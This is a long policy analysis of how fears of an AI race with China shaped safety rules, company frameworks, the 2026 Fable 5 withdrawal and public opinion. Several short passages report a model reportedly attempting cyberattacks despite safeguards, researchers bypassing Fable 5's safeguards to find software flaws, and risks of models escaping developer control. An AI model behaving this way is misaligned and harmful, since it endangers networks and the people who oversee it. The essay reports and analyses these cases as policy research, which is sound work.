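Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Technology companies soon used those fears to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg appeared before the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. He warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would cause the United States to fall behind Chinese competitors.

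People have since used the race argument to support opposite policies. The Biden administration cited the race when it restricted chip exports, but Biden also signed an executive order on AI safety, so belief in a race did not stop him from adding safeguards. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls so that China doesn't build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, wants looser controls and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. A company's commercial interest therefore predicts its position on chip controls better than its belief in a race does.

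OpenAI made especially heavy use of the argument in March 2025, when the White House asked for comments on its planned AI strategy. According to Transformer, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, including faster construction of data centres and looser copyright limits on training data. Abiri quotes its warning of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Copyright law would cost OpenAI money whether or not China had an AI industry, which is a reason to suspect that the company would have asked for much of this anyway. (Transformer is not a neutral observer. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for work on catastrophic risks.)

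Companies have also paid for campaigns aimed at voters. In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran Facebook and television advertisements about a race with China. That August, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million. It supports candidates who favour the industry's agenda and opposes policies that it says would help China gain AI superiority.

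This spending shows companies expect the argument to help them, but it does not always help. Leading the Future's directors said New York's RAISE Act would "open the door for China to win the global race for AI leadership", according to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*. New York's governor signed a version of the bill anyway.

### California's SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety protocols. It would also have made companies liable if they neglected required precautions and their technology caused major harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

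Opponents had cited competition with China well before the veto. Andreessen Horowitz warned on a website it set up that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. In a letter to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, OpenAI (2024) wrote that federal rules would help the United States keep its advantage over countries like China, and that the federal government should handle matters of national security. Wiener replied that the company hadn't criticised any of the bill's provisions, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

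Newsom did not adopt this argument in public. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) never mentions China. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He also disagreed with the claim, one of OpenAI's main points, that California had no role in regulating AI's implications for national security.

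Many of the bill's supporters didn't believe Newsom's stated reason for the veto. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, points out that Newsom had worried about a "chilling effect" on small companies, then complained that the bill left small models alone. He would surely have resisted a broader bill more. The blogger suggests three likelier motives: concern for the industry, successful lobbying and Newsom's presidential ambitions. Thad Kousser, a political scientist quoted by KQED, suggests more charitably that officials without technical knowledge heard many companies call the bill dangerous and chose what seemed the safer course.

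Newsom's remarks support the idea that he was worried about the industry. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said 12 days before the veto, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). But he was talking about California's competitiveness, which would suffer if a company moved from San Francisco to Texas, even though the move wouldn't help China.

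Opponents also raised objections that had nothing to do with China, any of which could have persuaded the governor. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected to liability regardless of fault and to requirements that companies check their customers' identities and that developers be able to shut models down. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill premature and said it duplicated federal efforts. Critics quoted by Fortune (2024) found its language too vague and feared that developers would be liable for what customers did with their models.

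Events a year later make the race an even less likely explanation for the veto. In August 2025 OpenAI's head of global affairs told Newsom that Chinese companies would benefit if states burdened their American rivals with inconsistent standards, and asked him to imagine the Space Race if rules had held back California's aerospace industry (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). The next month Newsom signed SB 53, which covers the same developers as the vetoed bill but relies mostly on disclosure. He signed it even though the race argument had grown louder, so the design of the bills probably mattered more. The veto is weak evidence that the race with China weakened safeguards, and partial evidence that fear of losing companies did.

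### Biden's order and "Winning the Race"

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had told federal agencies to address risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. David Sacks later said that DeepSeek's R1 model, released the day of the repeal, had proved Trump right. But R1 cannot have caused the repeal, because the Republican Party had already promised it in its 2024 platform. The party objected that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI.

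Trump gave similar reasons three days after the repeal, in an order reprinted in the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He called for AI free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and told officials to undo anything done under Biden's order that stood in the way of American "dominance". He did not mention China or a race, though dominance implies a rival, so competition was clearly on his mind. But the repeal is weak evidence that appeals to the race weakened safeguards, because Trump also disliked regulation and Biden's social policies, which gave him enough reason to act.

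Six months later the White House made the race central to its policy. *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) is titled "Winning the Race", and its introduction opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance". It describes Biden's order as the forerunner of an "onerous regulatory regime". Axios (2025) concluded that the plan gave the industry permission to move as fast as it liked "in the name of global competition".

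The plan's details are more mixed. It tells agencies to repeal rules that needlessly hinder AI, to consider withholding AI funds from states with burdensome laws, and to review investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, began under Biden. But it also calls for investment in making AI systems easier to understand and control, for government testing of frontier models for national security risks, and for work on biosecurity. Officials who believed in the race therefore kept the safeguards most closely tied to national security and targeted those that looked like ordinary business regulation.

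The race is not always the plan's reason for weakening safeguards. The plan tells the government's standards institute to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to AI risks, but it does so in a chapter on free speech and American values. Its instruction to repeal burdensome rules builds on an earlier order, "Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation", which wasn't specific to AI. The plan is therefore only partial evidence that appeals to the race weakened safeguards. Officials explicitly appealed to the race, but an administration that was cutting rules everywhere would probably have cut some AI rules anyway.

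The plan may also have affected safeguards in China. Samm Sacks, who studies China at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. Transformer reports that at one gathering there, a Chinese participant said the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it is what the theory of a security dilemma predicts.

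Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's instructions to the armed forces fit the conditions better than any of these laws do. He stated his motive in the order itself, arguing that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. He therefore accepted a safety risk to reduce the risk of losing a race. The long-standing military desire to move faster than the enemy hardly counts as a rival explanation, because that is a race too. The order is strong evidence that racing lowered the standard of safety an official was prepared to accept, but it doesn't show which tests, if any, the armed forces then skipped.

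### The ban that failed

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Senators later changed it so that only states that held back from regulating AI could get federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure.

Supporters of the ban relied heavily on the argument that the United States was competing with China. Doug Kelly, head of the American Edge Project, said that the country was racing China "to lead the future of artificial intelligence" (Texas Tribune, 2025). The Senate Commerce Committee, led by the ban's sponsor, Ted Cruz, published a collection of endorsements, *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, including one that said a patchwork of state laws was holding the country back in a "global AI race against China". The White House and Republican leaders in both chambers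 also backed the ban at first.

The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to one. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) describes opposition from most Republican governors, from state lawmakers and from parents whose children had died after online harms. The ban had more support than the vote suggests. Cruz had almost agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, to cut it to five years and exempt laws protecting children and musicians. The ban failed when Blackburn pulled out, and Cruz himself voted to remove it.

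The ban's opponents still believed in a race with China. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, said that everyone in the movement agreed on the need to beat China but had "different prescriptions for doing so", according to the Associated Press' *How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban*. Adam Thierer, who first proposed the ban, thought that hostility to large technology companies had decided the outcome. The episode is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that appeals to the race weaken safeguards, since the race argument lost despite powerful backers and a sympathetic audience. But the argument did help the ban pass one chamber, so the ban seems to have come close to succeeding.

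### Where preemption stands

Congress did not act on a second attempt later that year either, and on 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that American companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order as reprinted in the Federal Register, gives three reasons for singling out state laws: fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups; some laws force "ideological bias" into models; and some regulate business beyond the state's borders.

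All three complaints would apply even without competition from China. A start-up in Ohio, for example, would still rather follow one set of rules than 50. But Trump presented these problems as obstacles to winning the race, and winning as the purpose of the order, so the race argument meets the conditions on timing and reliance.

It is harder to identify safeguards that the order removed. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones and deny some broadband money to states that have them, and the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state AI laws. The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, but the Commerce list and the FTC's statement were stalled in the spring, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built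 in Real Time*. The FTC didn't release a proposed statement for comment until July.

Two state measures did give way in 2026. Colorado replaced its 2024 law before any court had ruled on the suits against it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, told Broadband Breakfast that the new version drops many important safety and testing requirements. Federal pressure probably contributed, but Governor Polis had worried about the original law since he signed it, long before Trump's order, and companies had lobbied against it for their own reasons.

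In Utah the connection with the White House is much clearer. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill that would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House wrote to the Senate majority leader on 12 February that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and that the bill died in the Senate. Fiefia plans to bring it back. Four months after the letter, he beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, so opposing the White House on AI did not stop Republican voters from choosing him.

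The executive order is therefore only partial evidence that appeals to the race have weakened laws. Its author used the race to justify it, and the policy behind it defeated at least one safety bill, but the wish for a single set of national rules explains much of the same behaviour. States also kept legislating. In 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law after an industry group had asked for a veto.

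That group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from businesses adopting AI faster. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption, which CCIA assumed rather than measured. The group also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Even 131 laws could be a nuisance for a small company that sells in every state, though many of them cover narrow subjects.

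In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI and from punishing developers for crimes that other people commit with their products, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Under the proposal, states could still enforce general laws on fraud and child protection. Sacks again said that 50 sets of rules would "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race".

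Members of Congress have since demanded more in return. The bipartisan draft of June 2026 paired a three-year freeze on state rules for AI development with federal duties for the largest developers. Broadband Breakfast reports that independent auditors would have checked these developers every six months and fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day. A narrower successor, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July. It would have barred states from adding duties on developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

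By December 2026 Congress had still not overridden any state AI law, and a broad override had become less likely after Democrats won both chambers in November. Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, now wants "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author and add audits for companies whose AI helps to build new AI. After 18 months of appeals to the race, the leading bill would give companies more duties than they had at the start.

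### Europe's postponement

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties, which were due to apply nine months later. It said companies still lacked the technical standards and guidance they needed, and some countries had not chosen the authorities to enforce the law. This was true. The standard for quality management systems, for example, came out only in August 2026, the month the duties would have begun.

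The Commission wanted the duties to start soon after the standards were ready, with a deadline in case the standards were late. The final text instead sets fixed dates of December 2027 and August 2028. Legislators also added a ban on "nudification" apps, which suggests they were not trying to weaken the Act wherever they could.

Competition may still have influenced the Commission. Abiri notes that its April 2025 AI plan committed to making Europe "a global leader" and stressed competitiveness, and that the Trump administration was pressing allies to deregulate. Draghi's report had compared Europe unfavourably with the United States a year earlier. These pressures may explain why the Commission chose a long delay over a rushed effort to finish the standards. However, Draghi's complaint was about growth and productivity, and a European official can want cheaper rules without believing that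 one country will win AI and the others lose. The postponement is therefore partial evidence that concern about competitiveness influenced the Commission, but only weak evidence that race framing did. China's softening of its generative AI rules in 2023 may be a closer match for race framing, if fear of the American lead motivated it.

### What companies promise, and on what conditions

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that lists the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions that each ability requires. All three have made some of these precautions depend on what their competitors do.

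Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. It must first confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. The reasoning is partly sound, because OpenAI's refusal to help with a cyberattack protects fewer people if anybody can already get that help from another company's model. But a second unguarded model can still add to the danger, for instance if it is better at the task, and OpenAI itself decides whether its model would.

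In its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones, but it did not list conditions as OpenAI did. Such clauses only permit lower safeguards, so they are not evidence that any company has lowered them.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped the central promise of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which was to stop training more capable models if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. The October 2024 version already had a similar exception for reckless rivals, but the company promised that if it used the exception, it would acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it made little sense to bind the company alone while competitors pressed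 ahead. Anthropic also cited a political shift towards competitiveness and growth, and the difficulty of measuring the risks. It added regular public reports on risk, and it still expects to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it leads the field and sees a significant risk of catastrophe.

This is strong evidence that competition can weaken a safeguard. Anthropic made a specific promise, removed it and gave its rivals' behaviour as a reason. It also had commercial motives, but these were competitive too, since stopping would have meant losing ground to rivals. The case is only partial evidence about *national* race framing. Anthropic's closest rivals, OpenAI and Google, are also American, and it would have faced much the same pressure without foreign competitors. National framing matters indirectly, through the political climate that Anthropic described, because a company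 that expects the government to restrict its competitors has much less reason to give up a promise.

Google gave a more clearly national reason in February 2025, when it removed a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. This meets the conditions on timing and reliance. But the case is partial evidence, because Google also had a growing commercial reason to drop the pledge. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer, and the pledge prevented Google from competing for some of that work.

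### Did the lost safeguards do any good?

People who defend these decisions say the rules were expensive and did little for safety. That is a fair criticism of several of them. Biden's order applied mainly to the government, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, and Trump renamed the federal institute that tests AI models but kept it. Colorado's original law worried even Scott Alexander, who supports safety rules for frontier developers. In Europe, duties without standards would have left small firms guessing how to comply and paying consultants for advice that might be wrong.

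The defence is hard to test against experience because most of the lost safeguards were never in force. SB 1047 never became law, Colorado replaced its 2024 act before it took effect, and Europe's requirements for high-risk AI have yet to begin. Nobody can count the accidents these measures would have prevented or the products they would have delayed. Biden's reporting requirement was in force for little more than a year.

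The defence is weakest for rules on frontier developers. Fiefia's bill in Utah resembled California's SB 53, and the estimates for SB 53 and the RAISE Act suggest a loss of about three days of the American lead over China. A third state requiring much the same plans and reports would have added little to that loss. The White House may have had a good reason to prefer one national law to several state laws, but when it opposed the Utah bill in February 2026, there was no national law to take the bill's place.

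## Can rivalry produce stricter safeguards?

Fear of a rival can lead a government to restrict AI as well as to deregulate it. An official who worries about falling behind China will want companies to release models quickly, but one who worries that Chinese spies will steal a model, or use it to break into American networks, has a reason to hold it back. In 2026 the Trump administration, which had spent the previous year removing AI rules, acted on both worries.

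### From a voluntary order to a forced withdrawal

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking, and the White House began work on an order about such models. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), Trump pulled an early version on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would hinder American companies competing with Chinese models. That draft would have asked developers to share models with the government up to 90 days in advance. The order he signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), allows up to 30 days. Concern about competition with China may therefore have cut the maximum time for government testing by two-thirds.

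Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to select. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised a compulsory licence. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that the administration still had little desire to regulate the industry.

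Ten days later, on 12 June, the same administration's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, on 9 June. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models.

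Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, so withdrawing Fable 5 did little to deny China that ability. Officials could still reasonably have feared that a more serious bypass would follow. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) acknowledged that somebody would probably find one eventually.

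On 26 June Lutnick allowed a limited group of organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after being unavailable for 19 days. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and had promised the government expanded early access to its most advanced models.

OpenAI also accepted a government request to restrict its release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, reports that OpenAI objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

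The withdrawal of Anthropic's models meets two of the conditions for attributing a decision to fear of a rival, because Lutnick cited the threat from China and Russia as a reason and did so at the time. But he may have had another motive. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a security blacklist. A person close to Anthropic also told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. The request to OpenAI, which was not on the blacklist, suggests that the dispute with Anthropic was not the only reason. The episode is therefore partial evidence that rivalry can tighten a safeguard.

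Lutnick's stated fear of what a rival might do with an American model also differs from the fear of losing a race. A country can worry about a rival using its model however far ahead it is. A long lead may even strengthen that worry, because the rival has more to gain by getting hold of the model.

### Why critics call this a licensing system

Conner (2026) describes the arrangement as "de facto" licensing in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Conner reasons that the government now acts as a licensing authority because it decides what standard a powerful model must meet, who may use it early and when the public may have it. Congress has not passed a law creating such a system. Conner argues that the export controls on Anthropic serve as an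 implicit threat to any company that declines to take part.

The threat of a shutdown can make a voluntary request hard to refuse. OpenAI waited 12 days for approval, while Anthropic lost 19 days to a shutdown. If a day of delay costs as much as a day of shutdown, a company does better to accept the delay when refusing carries more than roughly a 63% chance of a shutdown (12 ÷ 19). But a shutdown is worse, because customers have already built products on the model. If a day of shutdown costs three times as much as a day of delay, accepting is better when the chance is above roughly 21%.

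Critics on the right agree with Conner. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the June order, in practice, an involuntary preapproval system. In Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, Adam Thierer, who first proposed the failed ban on state AI laws, said Trump's team seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden had.

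The word "licensing" overstates the government's legal power. According to Reuters, export control experts doubted that the Commerce Department had the authority to act as it did, because customers use these models remotely and export rules do not control remote access. Before the withdrawal, Just Security published an argument that courts would quickly stop a permit system with no legal basis. A company could therefore refuse to comply and might win in court. But a lawsuit can take years, and a frontier model may lead the field for only a few months, so the threat can work even if the government would eventually lose.

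### What remains secret

The administration finished its voluntary framework by early August and told companies it would not publish it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government replied on 30 October, listing 30 documents totalling 60 pages and withholding all of them. One is the seven-page framework itself, and 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model.

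The public therefore does not know what the framework requires, which models it covers or which companies have joined. Conner adds that it is unclear whether companies may share covered models with foreign governments. The administration argues that disclosure could seriously damage national security. This is a good reason to hide the test questions, since a spy could learn from them what American officials think a model can do, but a much weaker reason to hide the definition of a covered model. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that officials have long published the thresholds in export rules, such as encryption strength, while keeping their assessment methods classified.

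Discretion lets officials respond within hours to a danger that nobody foresaw, whereas a fixed threshold may soon be out of date. But companies cannot prepare for a threshold they cannot see. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House raised this problem in a letter to Lutnick published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), asking whether other available models had the same abilities as Anthropic's and whether the department had judged them all by the same standard.

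Secrecy also makes abuse harder to detect. An administration could approve one company's model and delay a competitor's for political reasons, and outsiders would have no criteria to check the decision against. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in May that a government able to block a company's revenue could demand concessions, including over what models may output.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes keeping emergency powers but limiting officials' discretion. Before suspending a widely used model, the government would have to publish its criteria and make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm. Congress would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The article also warns that companies may stop telling the government about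 problems if their own disclosures can trigger a shutdown. This would be a serious loss because officials rely on developers for much of what they know about unreleased models.

The new concern with security has weakened some outside checks. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in June officials told CAISI, the government's civilian testing body, to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out Trump's order. CAISI later published its findings on Kimi K3. The White House also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British government testers until an American review was complete, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Britain has since resumed testing some of the latest models. Foreign testers may pose a security risk, but they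 may also find faults that the Americans missed.

### Chips and model weights

Chip export controls are an older safeguard, adopted largely because of rivalry. Unlike the order against Anthropic, which limited who could use a powerful model, they limit who can build one. Controlling chips is easier than controlling a finished model that anyone can download. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish a model's weights, so export controls must apply at the right chokepoints. The most advanced chips are an obvious chokepoint because very few companies can make them.

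These controls protect Americans from some uses of Chinese AI but do nothing to make American models safer. Their main benefit for safety at home is a longer lead, but that won't make companies more careful if officials are unwilling to give up any of it. The models of AI races suggest that a hostile rival that can still catch up may also respond to the controls by gambling on an unfinished system.

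Protecting model weights has fewer drawbacks. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. Theft helps a rival catch up and makes misuse easier, so people who fear China and people who fear AI both have reason to prevent it. The June order made it national policy to protect American technology from theft by adversaries. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the president issued a memorandum three days later directing defence and intelligence officials to help companies secure their data centres and advanced AI. This help, which could include joint testing and technical support, is useful, but companies do not have to reach any particular level of security.

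### Which risks a security framing leaves out

The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattack. The June order and memorandum deal with some dangers much more fully than others:

| Risk | What the published policy does |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Uses tests of hacking ability to choose models for review |
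| Theft of models | Offers companies help with security |
| Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | Does not use these abilities to choose models for review |
| Loss of control | Tells security agencies to adopt controllable systems, but sets no test for the models companies use internally |
| Discrimination and consumer harm | Adds no protection beyond prosecuting criminals who use AI to break into computers |

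The gap on weapons is surprising, since a biological attack is a matter of national security. Researchers at IAPS, a think tank, want the NSA to consider biological, chemical and nuclear dangers, as well as a model's ability to speed up AI research. The framework may already cover these risks, but outsiders can't check because it is secret.

IAPS also urges the NSA to consider models that companies never intend to release. Developers often use their strongest models internally for months, and a model could escape its developer's control during that time, before any review tied to release. The order's emphasis on hostile users makes this risk easy to overlook. But security officials could treat loss of control as part of their job, because a system that breaks into computers without orders does much the same damage as a foreign hacker.

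Discrimination is harder to fit into a policy built around rivalry. Recruitment software that unfairly rejects older applicants does not help China, so an official whose only concern is China has little reason to fix it. Biden's order covered discrimination, but Trump's replacement does not. Laws that protect applicants, borrowers and patients need a justification other than rivalry.

### Does safety sell?

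Companies may adopt safeguards to win customers, even without government pressure. Independent testing can reassure a cautious buyer, such as a bank that lets an AI agent move money, and help determine whether a later failure came from the model or the buyer's use of it. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that secret government tests cannot build this trust. The bank learns that officials let the model through, but not what they tested or how the model performed.

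Customers like safeguards less when they get in the way. Anthropic set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, and users complained. The filter it added to satisfy the government interrupts ordinary coding work more often. A competitor with looser filters could win some of those users, even though Anthropic's stricter filters protect the public.

Chinese developers have recently begun to take safety more seriously. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg column from 1 December, Thorbecke (2026) cites an analysis in which only 3.6% of 857 model releases since 2021 came with a safety report from the developer. Tencent has since published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, including tests by outsiders, which no major Chinese AI company had done before. DeepSeek hired an outside evaluator to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control. Zhipu reviewed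 the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing its weights in stages, and Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest model closed.

Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro after the British and American report that the original K3 had attempted cyberattacks despite its safeguards. Foreign testing may have influenced the company, but Chinese regulators were also pressing for this reduction. Thorbecke attributes the general change to debate abroad about AI's dangers and to growing pressure in China, where officials are planning a law covering a model's whole life cycle.

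These examples show that fast-moving competitors can add safeguards, which weakens the claim that they would not match American caution. They are weaker evidence that safety attracts customers. A company may publish a safety report to please the Chinese government, and Alibaba may have kept its best model closed to charge for access. Better evidence would be buyers choosing a well-tested model over a cheaper one of similar ability.

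### What foreign customers learned

Safety can help a company sell abroad only if foreign customers trust that they will keep access to the product. The June withdrawal gave them reason to doubt that. A hospital in Munich that relied on Fable 5 lost it overnight through no fault of its own, under criteria that neither the hospital nor Anthropic could see. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models also weakened allies' cyber capabilities. The restrictions took a tool away from defenders as well as attackers, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift them.

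GlobalCapital's *Europe must bolster capital markets in response to US AI interventions* calls the episode a stark reminder of the risk of relying on technology that Europe does not control. In Britain, War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) describes anxiety in Westminster about an American "kill switch". Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, was confident in the relationship with Washington but said that countries relying on someone else's technology had to be realistic about how permanent any arrangement was.

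RANE warns that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. The danger to sales is easier to see than the danger to research, because Anthropic's customers lost access for 19 days but the company could keep developing its next model. Buyers who download a Chinese model can run it on their own computers, and no government can switch it off remotely. This also makes the model dangerous if its safeguards are poor, because its developer cannot withdraw it either.

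The number of customers who have switched is unknown, and most have no equally good alternative. GlobalCapital considers it fanciful to expect European companies to catch up with American AI developers soon. Cautious buyers are more likely to keep a second supplier or choose a slightly weaker model that they can run themselves. Published criteria would give them less reason to do so, because they could judge how likely another shutdown was, and the government could still withdraw a dangerous model.

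## Do voters accept weaker safeguards to stay ahead?

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but when pollsters make them choose, more would keep safety rules than drop them to go faster. The margin varies with the question, from 71 percentage points in one national poll to 10 in another.

### How much people care about leading

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans, which RAND funded from its own income and philanthropic gifts. People rated the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Some 72% chose 6 or more, and 37% chose 10. RAND concluded that the public shares the White House's view of AI as a contest the country must win. The answers do not support so strong a conclusion, because a 6 is only one point above the middle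 of the scale and nobody had to give anything up to choose a 10.

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) offered worded answers instead of a numerical scale. In late June 2026, 43% of 3,488 adults said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too important or not at all. The first two groups total 77%, close to RAND's 72%, so RAND's figure probably includes many people who care only moderately. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call leading extremely or very important (54% versus 34%), and people over 65 were more than twice as likely to do so as those under 30.

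Neither survey compared leadership with other goals, but a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC did in autumn 2026. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China. People rated each goal separately, so they could rate both highly.

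In a March 2026 poll, AI guardrails and copyright protection were also more popular than the view that it matters for America to lead China in technology (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations, commissioned the poll and had an interest in the result because AI puts its members' jobs at risk.

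### When people have to choose

In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter AI rules that might let China take the lead. A majority still wanted the rules (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Republicans were more opposed than Democrats or independents, but more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. The firm had found similar results among 2,299 voters in March 2025 (Change Research, *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*).

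*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a 2025 survey that Gallup ran in partnership with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which works on American competitiveness and so had no obvious reason to want a result in favour of caution. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters. Napolitan News Service (2026) paid for a poll of 1,000 registered voters that March. Politico's *Poll* (2026), published in May, separated Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement from those who do not.

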